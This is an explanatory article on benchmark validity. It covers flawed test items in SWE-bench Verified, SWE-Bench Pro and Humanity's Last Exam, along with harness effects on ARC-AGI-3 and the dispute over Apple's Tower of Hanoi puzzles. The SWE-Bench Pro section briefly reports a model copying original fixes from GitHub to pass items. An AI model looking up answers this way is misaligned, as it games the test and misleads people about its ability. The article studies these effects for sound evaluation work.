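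The estimated maximum depends on assumptions about how many items are flawed, and more flaws would lower it. OpenAI gives 59.4% as a minimum, and it did not audit the 362 items that o3 solved reliably. Some of those could also have tests that reject other correct solutions.

The estimate also relies on the false assumption that no model passes a flawed item. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not call for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The bug reports and their fixes are public, and OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some of them from memory.

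Suppose the top scorer had also passed 31 of the 82 flawed items. Its other 374 successes would be on sound items, so it would have failed 44 sound items instead of 13. Flawed items would then account for 51 of its 95 failures, compared with 82 if it had failed every flawed item. By the same reasoning, a model that remembers more of the answers can score above 84% on this benchmark without being any better at programming.

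### A second estimate

Aggarwal and Hu used a different method to examine all 500 items. They had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each description and its tests and check whether a reasonable correct fix could fail the tests. They counted an item as flawed only when both models flagged it. In a trial on items already known to be flawed or good, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones.

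It flagged 117 of the 500 items, or 23%. The 30 best systems on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged items and 88% of the others. Flagged items can therefore be solved, so subtracting all 117 from the maximum would be wrong. If 31% were the chance that a correct fix passes a flagged item, the attainable maximum would be (383 + 0.31 × 117)/500, or again about 84%. The close match with the first estimate is partly luck. Some of the failed fixes were wrong, which biases the 31% downward, and some of the successful ones may have come from memory, which would bias it upward.

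Aggarwal and Hu then checked how many failed fixes might have been correct. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the test requirements that the descriptions did not support, and 61% of 2,186 failed fixes passed the new tests. More fixes will pass easier tests whether or not the originals were unfair, so the researchers also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed fixes passed those. If every fix that passed on the flagged items were correct, the typical top system would gain 45 items, or 9 percentage points, but the true gain is probably smaller.

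### Why an earlier screening missed the flaws

People had already screened SWE-bench Verified for these problems. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had overly specific tests, vague descriptions and tests that could fail because of the computer's set-up. For the 2024 version, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of its items, three to an item, and OpenAI kept 500. At least 82 of those 500 (16%) were still flawed.

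The 93 experienced engineers who worked on screening SWE-bench Verified judged the items but did not have to solve them. Someone who reads a description next to a working fix and its tests can see that they fit together, but has to imagine another correct fix to notice that the tests are too strict. Weak tests are also hard to spot. *UTBoost* (2025) found 26 items in the screened benchmark whose tests did not check enough.

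A person who solves an item without seeing the tests has to choose function names and return values, and running the tests then shows whether they accept those choices. A human solution is therefore stronger evidence that an item is sound than a human opinion is. But one passing solution shows only that the tests accept one correct fix. If the tests reject half of all correct fixes, three independent correct fixes would still all pass about one time in eight (0.5³), and the flaw would go unnoticed.

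An auditor can prove that a test is too strict by writing a correct solution that fails it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies this idea to SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks used for training. Whenever a test looked too strict, two AI agents each wrote a fix that followed the task description but differed from the original fix in the suspect detail. The audit found that tests could reject correct work in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, and the two agents agreed on 963 of these.

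### SWE-Bench Pro: 30% broken, 80% solved

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public items involve larger code changes. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation.

An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious items. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 items (27.4%) to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspicious item, and the count was 249 (34.1%). OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%.

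The best model had already scored 80.3%, above the maximum of about 70% that would apply if correct work always failed on broken items. This is partly because some items counted as broken have weak tests, which help a model. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's items. Strict tests also accept some correct fixes.

Models could also look up the answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied the original fix from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the items it solved. Without access to GitHub, it solved only 237 of those items. The other 114 make up almost 16% of the benchmark.

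Flawed items were not the main reason for the early score of 23.3%. Even if the model had lost credit on every flawed item because of the flaw, that would explain only about 30 of the 77 percentage points it was missing. The later rise in scores shows that better systems could answer most of the items it failed, though some of the gain may come from looking up answers.

Dan and colleagues, some of whom are from Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, have since repaired 391 items and removed 89. In 141 of those 480 items, the main problem was that the tests enforced a requirement the instructions never stated. In another 247, it was the grading software or the computing environment. Some of the remaining problems had made items too easy, for example by giving away part of the solution.

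To check each rewrite of disputed instructions, they had a second engineer, who had not seen the original item or its fix, solve the item from the new text. They accepted the rewrite only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. In one repaired item, a program has to list the applications on a Mac. The old instructions said to use the folder name when an application's name was unreadable. Models therefore reported `Sample.app`, but the correct answer in the tests was `Sample`. No system had solved the item before the repair, but all five systems shown solved it after the instructions said to drop the `.app` ending.

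Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 remaining items, a score of 99.4%. Each item has been solved by at least one system, so the attainable maximum is now close to 100%. The models may remember some of the fixes from training, so their scores are better evidence that the items are sound than that the models can program well.

### How selection on model failure concentrates flaws

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only items that o3 had not solved consistently, and flaws are more common among such items than in the benchmark as a whole. Flawed items are also overrepresented when designers build a new benchmark from the questions that existing models get wrong.

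Suppose a designer collects 1,000 questions, and 5% of them have wrong answer keys. The models match the key on 90% of the sound questions and on none of the flawed ones. The designer keeps only the questions where the models didn't match the key.

| | Sound | Wrong key | Share with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Models match the key (discarded) | 855 | 0 | 0% |
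| Models fail (kept) | 95 | 50 | 34% |

The designer has added no errors, but the share of items with wrong answer keys has risen from 5% to 34%, so the highest attainable score has fallen from 95% to 66%.

The effect depends on how good the models are. If they could answer only 20% of the sound questions, 760 sound questions would remain, and about 6% of the remaining questions would be flawed. If they could answer 99%, only nine or ten sound questions would remain, and about 84% would be flawed. As models improve, a benchmark built this way needs more careful checking.

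SWE-bench Verified shows the same pattern. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the items that none of the 30 best systems solved, but 5% of those that at least 90% of the systems solved. Strict tests cause failures, so items with such tests are more likely to go unsolved, but the judges may also be quicker to suspect a hard item. Aggarwal and Hu's experiment with loosened tests suggests that many of the flags were right.

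### Humanity's Last Exam: how the questions got in

Humanity's Last Exam used this kind of selection from the start. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, describe the procedure in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Academics submitted questions with answers and worked solutions, and several leading models of 2024 tried each question. A question with a written answer went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered it correctly, since that might be a lucky guess.

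The makers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. Human reviewers then narrowed these to the 2,500 in the public exam. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but the makers did not expect them to verify each solution in full.

Even a low error rate among the submissions could have led to a much higher one among the surviving questions. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and the models matched none of them, about 2,100 of the 13,000 surviving questions, or 16%, would have had wrong keys. This estimate is rough because question writers could change a question and submit it again. A prize fund of $500,000 also gave them a reason to keep trying until the models failed.

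### The dispute over its answers

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for scientific research, used human experts and AI to examine the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading based on published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

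The makers had already paid people to report errors and, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, removed every error correctly reported by March 2025. They also recruited students from leading US universities to fully solve two samples of 200 questions. They used the first sample to find and fix common problems, and estimated from the second that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers. Their estimate for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions was about 18%.

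They argue that the number depends heavily on how auditors settle disagreements. If one dissenting reviewer were enough to mark a question as wrong, the 18% would become 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Some answers also come from the authors' own experiments, so a literature search may not find support for them.

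These are good reasons not to rely on a single reviewer. But an answer that outsiders can't confirm is also a problem for a benchmark, because nobody can tell whether a model that disagrees with it is wrong. If every disputed answer is wrong, the makers' own figures would put the highest possible score at about 85% for the whole exam and 82% for the biology, chemistry and health questions. FutureHouse's figure would put it at about 71% for biology and chemistry.

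### What correcting the exam did to scores

In early 2026, Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba published a check of all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions affected only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring. The table shows accuracy on the questions without images. The "revised" columns cover only questions where the question itself or its stored answer changed.

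| Model | All, original | All, corrected | Revised, original | Revised, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 points on the revised questions. If its accuracy on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the total. The same calculation gives a similar figure for most of the other models. About a quarter of the questions therefore needed a change that could affect the score, but not all of these were unanswerable before, since models answered some of the original versions correctly.

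GPT-5.2 was missing 67 points, and flawed questions explain about 10 of them. It lost the other 57 on questions it still got wrong after the corrections. Some of these may also be flawed, because there were 689 questions the researchers could not settle.

The same figures imply that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unrevised questions and 52.5% on the revised ones after correction. Selecting questions that models failed would produce a gap like this, because a sound question had to be hard enough for the models of 2024 to fail it, while an easy question could get in if its key was wrong. A less favourable explanation is that Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as supporting evidence when making repairs, which could have biased some of the new keys towards the answers models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. Gemini 3 Pro shows almost no gap, so neither effect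 can be large for every model.

### Flaws matter more as scores rise

GPT-4o missed 97 points when the exam appeared. If a quarter of the questions were impossible to get right, they would account for only about 25 of those points. How the questions were selected explains most of the rest.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Gemini 3 Pro led with 38.3% in January 2026, according to Riemer and Peter. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 53% that June, even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a test called HLE-Diamond.

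Claude Fable 5 scored 53%, and flawed items could explain a large part of the missing 47 points. If 15.4% of the answers are wrong and the model matched none of them, they explain about a third of the gap. If 26% are wrong, as the corrected version implies, they would explain more than half. The model's refusals could account for up to 9 more points. That would leave between 12 and 23 points for sound questions that it tried to answer and got wrong.

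## Did the way the model was tested cause the failure?

If researchers repaired every flawed item in case B, ten failures caused by the test conditions would still remain. A human baseline can't reveal these failures, because people may do well under conditions in which a capable model fails. Researchers have to change the conditions and run the model again to find them.

### Competence and performance

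Psychologists and linguists faced this problem long before anyone tested language models, so they separate competence from performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates the difference with speech. An English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the correct form, or lose track of a long sentence because human memory is limited. The same speaker will also fail to understand Mandarin, but that is because they don't know the language.

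Behaviour alone often doesn't show which kind of failure has occurred. Babies let go of their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore devised a test that needs no hand control. They showed babies objects that either rested on a surface or floated without support. The babies looked longer at the floating ones, apparently surprised.

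Firestone argues for "species-fair" comparisons between people and machines, in which neither side loses points for limits unrelated to the ability under test. Research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, provides three ways to make a comparison fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a photo of a cat can make a classifier label it a dog, although people see no difference. But the classifier receives every pixel exactly, and the human eye does not. When researchers looked for changes that would fool classifiers fitted with a simulated retina, the altered cat looked like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.
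- Give people the machine's limits. A classifier labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seemed bizarre, but it had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People who also had to pick from such labels agreed with the classifier more often than chance would predict.
- Fit the task to each side. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photo until the piece shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy collapses. On the same pieces, classifiers got worse only gradually. But the researchers had used human results to choose the pieces. On pieces chosen with a classifier, the classifier's accuracy collapsed in the same way.

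In each case, a difference that had looked fundamental depended at least partly on the set-up.

### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, distinguish a model's performance from its competence without using the word "know". They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They point out that researchers often use this distinction to question a model's successes, which may come from memorised answers, but rarely to question its failures.

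An auxiliary factor is a demand or constraint that is not part of the ability being tested but can cause failure. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds.

The first is an extra task demand. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model is sensitive to grammar. They can show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which sentence is better, or they can check which one it assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives higher scores, because the first also requires the model to make an explicit judgement about language. Millière and Rathkopf consider this judgement a real demand because it lowers the score, and an auxiliary one because judging sentences is a different ability from tracking grammar.

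The second kind is a limit on computation at test time. One experimental model refines its internal state over many rounds before it answers. In one question, someone putting glow sticks into jars had to get larger jars because the "___" were too big. The same model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the right answer, "glow sticks", after more. Switching off a model's extended reasoning, as *StateSight* did, can have a similar effect. So can a cap on output length, which became an issue in the dispute over Apple's Tower of Hanoi tests.

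The third kind is interference between mechanisms inside the model. Researchers trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. The networks first memorised the sums in their training data and then developed a general method. For a while the memorised answers interfered with this method, so the networks still failed on new sums even though the method worked. The researchers discovered this by examining the networks' internal calculations. Millière and Rathkopf consider that the most direct way to check whether an auxiliary factor caused a failure, but outsiders cannot do it when a company keeps its model's internals private.

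People can disagree about whether a demand is auxiliary. In one kind of letter puzzle, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver must work out what MNO becomes (MNQ). Language models did well on such puzzles, but their scores fell when Lewis and Mitchell scrambled the order of the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in the scrambled alphabet, which the models did badly without running code. Both sides accept that the scores fell, but they disagree about whether counting through an unfamiliar order is part of reasoning by analogy, and more test results alone cannot settle that.

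### An inflated picture of people

Test conditions can also favour humans without anyone noticing. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* (Buckner, 2019) uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring other minds against an exaggerated idea of human ability. In some studies comparing children with chimpanzees, the children sat on a familiar adult's lap while the chimpanzees faced strangers through a plastic screen. Researchers could overlook this difference if they assumed that human reasoning did not depend on such support.

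Buckner finds the same error in the common complaint that neural networks need millions of examples while people need one. Human vision takes in at least ten images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes gets at least 6,000 views of it from changing angles. The brain also replays experiences during sleep, and Buckner estimates that this seemingly single example amounts to tens of thousands. Similarly, adults who can copy an unfamiliar written character after seeing it once have had years of practice with other characters.

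The remedy is to test people under the same conditions as the model. A study of grammar shows how much this can change the comparison between them.

### Forty practice trials against none

In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* (2024), Lampinen re-examined a finding that people handle certain complex sentences better than language models do. A typical item begins "The actors that the boy behind the daughters" and asks whether the next verb should be "interrupt" or "interrupts". The verb must be singular because its subject is "boy", but that noun sits between two plural nouns, the arrangement that was hardest for models.

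In the original work, people had 40 training trials covering every type of sentence, with feedback after every trial. The models were given no instructions or examples. They had learned from internet text, which is full of mistakes, and nothing in the test indicated that the next sentence should be correct. Lampinen searched the training data of one model, Chinchilla, for sentences with a similar pattern and checked a sample by hand. Of the 43 nested sentences in that sample, at least seven contained clear grammatical errors.

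Lampinen gave Chinchilla a few correct sentences before each item. The shortest version had two, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". These sentences were simpler than the test items and used different words.

| Examples before each item | Chinchilla's errors on the hardest sentences |
|---|---|
| None | 91.8% |
| Two | 19.2% |
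| Eight | 15.8% |

The model consistently chose the plural, since its 91.8% error rate was far above the 50% that guessing would produce. With two examples, it made fewer errors than people in every condition, averaged over three versions of the prompt. With eight examples, the detailed results show an error rate below 10% in seven of the eight conditions and 15.8% in the hardest, although one caption in the paper puts all eight below 10%. A model a tenth of Chinchilla's size also beat people when given the same prompts. When Lampinen added another level of nesting, Chinchilla's error rate on the hardest sentences rose to 38.7%, still lower than the human error rate on the easier version.

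Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people did not do clearly better than chance the first time they saw the hardest sentences after training. They may have improved with practice, but only 55 people finished the experiment and each saw this type of sentence five times, so the sample is too small to be sure. Anyone who assumed that adults handle such sentences perfectly would have held the model to a standard that people did not meet.

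Lampinen tested whether the examples had taught Chinchilla the structure or just shown it what kind of text to produce, by replacing them with eight sentences that contained several nouns and verbs but no nesting. Chinchilla's error rate on the hardest sentences rose somewhat but stayed well below the human rate. The model therefore didn't need a demonstration of the structure, and the examples probably helped mainly by indicating that correct sentences should follow.

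The comparison is still not exact. People read Italian, looked for mistakes, and could respond up to the end of the sentence, while the model read English and had to choose the verb at once. Chinchilla is also far behind current models, so the study matters today for its method, in which a few lines of text reversed a conclusion about what people can do and models can't.

### ARC-AGI-3: one model, several scores

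When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, its puzzle games seemed to show a large gap in ability between people and models. People could finish every game, while the four leading models that *ARC-AGI-3* lists scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored below 0.5%, and ARC Prize then reviewed 160 of their replays to see where their reasoning went wrong.

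A model plays a game through a harness, which is software that sends it each screen, carries out its moves and controls what it keeps from earlier turns. ARC Prize deliberately used a minimal harness with no tools. ARC Prize told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win and that its entire reply would carry over to the next turn.

Before the launch, researchers had tried other harnesses. A team at Duke University built one that let the model run Python code to search and reorganise the record of its earlier moves. On a variant of the environment TR87, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. On BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that models could read the screens and send moves well enough, since the same model had nearly completed TR87. It also concluded that specially built harnesses were a poor measure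 of general progress, because their gains did not carry over to other games.

In July 2026, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games used for official results and 13.3% on the public ones. It found two problems in the official harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once the total exceeded 175,000 characters. Each screen has 4,096 cells (64 × 64), so the record could hold at most 42 screens, even at one character per cell.

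OpenAI then ran the model with two settings its own products use. One kept the private reasoning, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues went much further in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what happens on screen, and use it to plan moves. Schema doesn't change the model itself.

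| Software around GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| Schema | 95.35% |

With the official harness, the model was 86.7 points short of a perfect score. OpenAI's settings closed 29% of that gap (25 points), and Schema closed about 95% of it. How much of the failure we attribute to test conditions therefore depends on which kinds of help we count as only changing those conditions.

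The same results illustrate Buckner's warning. OpenAI estimates from the published game records that humans average 48% on the public games, well below a perfect score. With the two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol was about 10 points behind that average. The 62-point gap to "humans" is its distance from a perfect score.

By September 2026, the harness had an even larger effect on a stronger model. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both its standard harness and a "provider adapter", which uses OpenAI's methods for keeping reasoning and summarising history. It ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

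| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% is the best of six results, but the others are so close that picking the best one makes little difference. With the standard harness, scores depend heavily on effort, and low effort does worse than none. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. Faisal reports that a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with the adapter by December 2026.

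Scores from the public and semi-private games are not interchangeable. ARC Prize described the public games as easier in its April paper but calls them harder in its later testing policy.

### Which score shows the model's own ability?

ARC Prize originally argued that a general intelligence should handle a new task without special software, just as people walked into its testing centre and played without preparation. Using the same minimal harness for every model also makes it possible to compare companies' models directly. OpenAI replied that a benchmark score always reflects the settings as well as the model, and that the fairest settings are the ones the model was trained with and that customers use.

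The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a response from François Chollet, who created the benchmark series. He rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Different companies' models may therefore run under different settings, which he considers acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and uses them to answer different questions.

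*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, is more critical. It argues that the 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. It also objects to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Astra had the adapter and Sol had the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

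That last point is right. The newer model did eight times as well under the same minimal conditions, so the harness was not the only reason for the earlier low scores. But the contrast between a model and an assembled system is less clear than TNW makes it, because the standard harness is also software and no score comes from the model alone. The adapter adds no information about the games, and any developer can use the same features.

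The human participants played without instructions, a scratch pad or a way to run code, but they could remember what they had just tried and why. The standard harness let a model do this only through its notes, so the adapter is closer to the human conditions in this respect. A third set-up was further from the human conditions because Astra could write and run code. Astra built its own maze solvers and planning programs, and ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

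The 99.9% score is therefore better evidence of whether Astra can work out unfamiliar games. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies under identical conditions, and it also shows how well Astra performs when its notes are its only memory.

### Does this excuse every failure?

If a few settings can triple a score, someone can defend any failing model by saying it would have passed with the right settings. But if a failure never counts against an ability, no result could show that the ability is absent. Lampinen notes that critics have long made this objection to the idea of competence.

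The objection works against vague excuses, but not against a claim that names a condition and predicts what will happen when it changes, because researchers can test that claim and find it false. With the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from failing to succeeding on TR87 but did no better on BP35. When Guo and colleagues let models enlarge and re-examine pictures, they missed fewer clues but made almost as many errors about depth as before.

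Firestone gives two older examples in which fairer tests confirmed a difference. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar needed to build complex sentences.

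In the second example, researchers trained nine image classifiers from the late 2010s to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, where people needed six examples, the best classifier was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone considers whether the comparison was unfair to the classifiers. Human limits such as blurry vision can't explain why people did better, and both people and classifiers chose between the same two answers. The task did not seem to favour people either, since even ducklings can learn something similar. A cleverer test might still reveal the ability, but after these checks it's reasonable to conclude that the classifiers lacked it.

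Lampinen advises putting as much care into the model's prompt as into the human instructions, which is a workable point to stop searching for better conditions when comparing models with people. If researchers refined the human training through pilot studies, they should refine the prompt too. A safety claim that a model cannot do something dangerous needs a longer search, because users who want the dangerous result will keep trying.

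### When help supplies the solution

A harness can also give a model too much help. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released one that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game. A program that chose moves at random would get the same score with this harness, so the score doesn't measure the model's ability.

That extreme case suggests a first test: give the same help to a weaker system. If the weaker system does just as well, the help explains the score. OpenAI's settings pass this test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with them, while Astra scored above 96% on the semi-private ones with similar features. The two sets differ in difficulty, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that large.

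Next, researchers should check whether the help contains any information about the test items. Retained reasoning contains only what the model produced. Lampinen's example sentences shared no nouns, verbs or prepositions with the test and left out its hardest structure. Lampinen also recommends trying several prompts, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky choice, and balancing them so that they don't hint at the answer. The prompts in this study used singular and plural nouns about equally often.

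If help reveals a general ability, it should also work on items its designers never saw. The Duke team developed its harness on three games, and the harness's mixed results on the others suggest it suited only some kinds of game. The 97.1% score is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could solve that variant of TR87 with suitable help, but weak evidence of how well the model handles unfamiliar games in general.

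Extra attempts also help a model. If a model finishes a game in 30% of its runs, keeping the better of two runs raises its chance of a recorded success to 51% (1 − 0.7²), and keeping the best of ten raises it to 97%. Zeng and colleagues reran GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher effort setting on every game where it scored below 80, and kept the higher score. This probably raised its total somewhat, while people had only one attempt at each game.

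The hardest cases are those in which the help does part of what the test is meant to measure. Schema contains no rules for any particular game, so the model still has to discover them. But ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test whether a system will explore, form a theory and plan without being told to, and Schema includes instructions to do all three. The score of 95.35% shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could work out most of these games when given a method, but not that it would have found the method by itself.

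The adapter has a similar problem with memory. ARC Prize's standard harness leaves the model to decide what to write down, which could reasonably count as part of learning a new game. On that view, Astra's 62.7% shows a real weakness in keeping useful notes, though a much narrower one than being unable to work out the games.

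## What caused reasoning models to fail Apple's puzzles?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, failed completely at simple puzzles once the puzzles grew large enough. Some readers concluded that the models could not really reason, and others blamed the test. Each explanation fits some of the failures. Some puzzles had no solution, some needed answers longer than the models could write, and others were fair puzzles that the models got wrong.

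### Four puzzles that grow

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used puzzles whose rules stay the same as their size increases.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves at size *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space, without moving backwards | (n + 1)² − 1 |
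| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to *n* |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *n* blocks into a target stack, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to *n* |

The researchers mainly compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answered without long reasoning. They also tested three other reasoning set-ups, including OpenAI's o3-mini at two effort levels. They analysed 25 responses per model at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a single illegal move.

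On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to zero or close to it. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models collapsed, those models wrote less reasoning, although they were usually well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit.

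### Tower of Hanoi: a long answer to an easy problem

To move *n* disks, a solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the *n* − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

The decisions don't get harder as the tower grows. On every odd-numbered move, the solver moves the smallest disk one peg further round, always in the same direction. That direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On every even-numbered move, the solver makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. A person could learn this rule in a minute and still take hours to carry it out on a tall tower.

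The models had to list every move as three numbers with brackets and commas, which takes roughly ten tokens per move. Claude and DeepSeek could write at most 64,000 tokens, including their reasoning.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Approximate tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,300 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 328,000 |

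With 13 or more disks, a complete answer would exceed the length limit, so failure is not evidence about reasoning ability. The revised text of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) leaves out these towers for this reason. Failure at 12 disks may not be evidence either, because the prompt told models to include the full list of moves in their reasoning as well as in their answer, and two copies would exceed the limit.

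But Claude's accuracy collapsed well before its answers reached the token limit. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, notes in his commentary *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks less than 80% of the time and with eight almost never. The eight-disk solution takes 2,600 tokens, far below the limit.

### A joke that many readers took seriously

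In the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Opus and Lawsen (2025) blamed the output limit for the collapse at eight disks too. The listed first author is Anthropic's model Claude Opus, and the second is Alex Lawsen, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

They assumed that a model had to write out the whole sequence of moves again at every step, so that the length grew with the square of the number of moves:

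tokens ≈ 5 × (2ⁿ − 1)²

The prompt asks for complete lists of candidate solutions, not a new list after each move. The results also contradict the formula, which gives about 80,600 tokens for seven disks and 325,000 for eight. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Claude solved many seven-disk puzzles, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts. The reply also miscalculates the largest tower these models could solve, putting it at seven or eight disks when its formula gives six.

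Lawsen had not meant the paper as a serious rebuttal. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as having intended "obvious satire" and realised the mistake after hearing from a researcher who regularly reviewed conference submissions of about the same quality. According to The Decoder, Lawsen called the paper a joke filled with errors. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, complained that people were still sharing it as a real refutation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) later repeated the mistaken claim about length, although it limited its own tests to Tower of Hanoi with at most eight disks.

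"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" was written as a joke, but it made at least two correct points. Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, and the number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

Opus and Lawsen also asked several models for a short computer program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They report very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens, but admit that they ran too few trials for a reliable estimate. Programs for this puzzle are common online, so success shows that the models knew the method, perhaps from memory, but not that they could carry out hundreds of steps themselves.

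### Why did eight disks defeat them?

Claude's success rate fell more between seven and eight disks than it would have if small slips had simply added up, as in the exercise made of ten simple additions. Suppose Claude solved seven disks 75% of the time. Eight disks need about twice as many moves, so at the same error rate per move, Claude would succeed about 0.75² ≈ 56% of the time. Its actual success rate was close to zero, so its error rate per move must have risen sharply.

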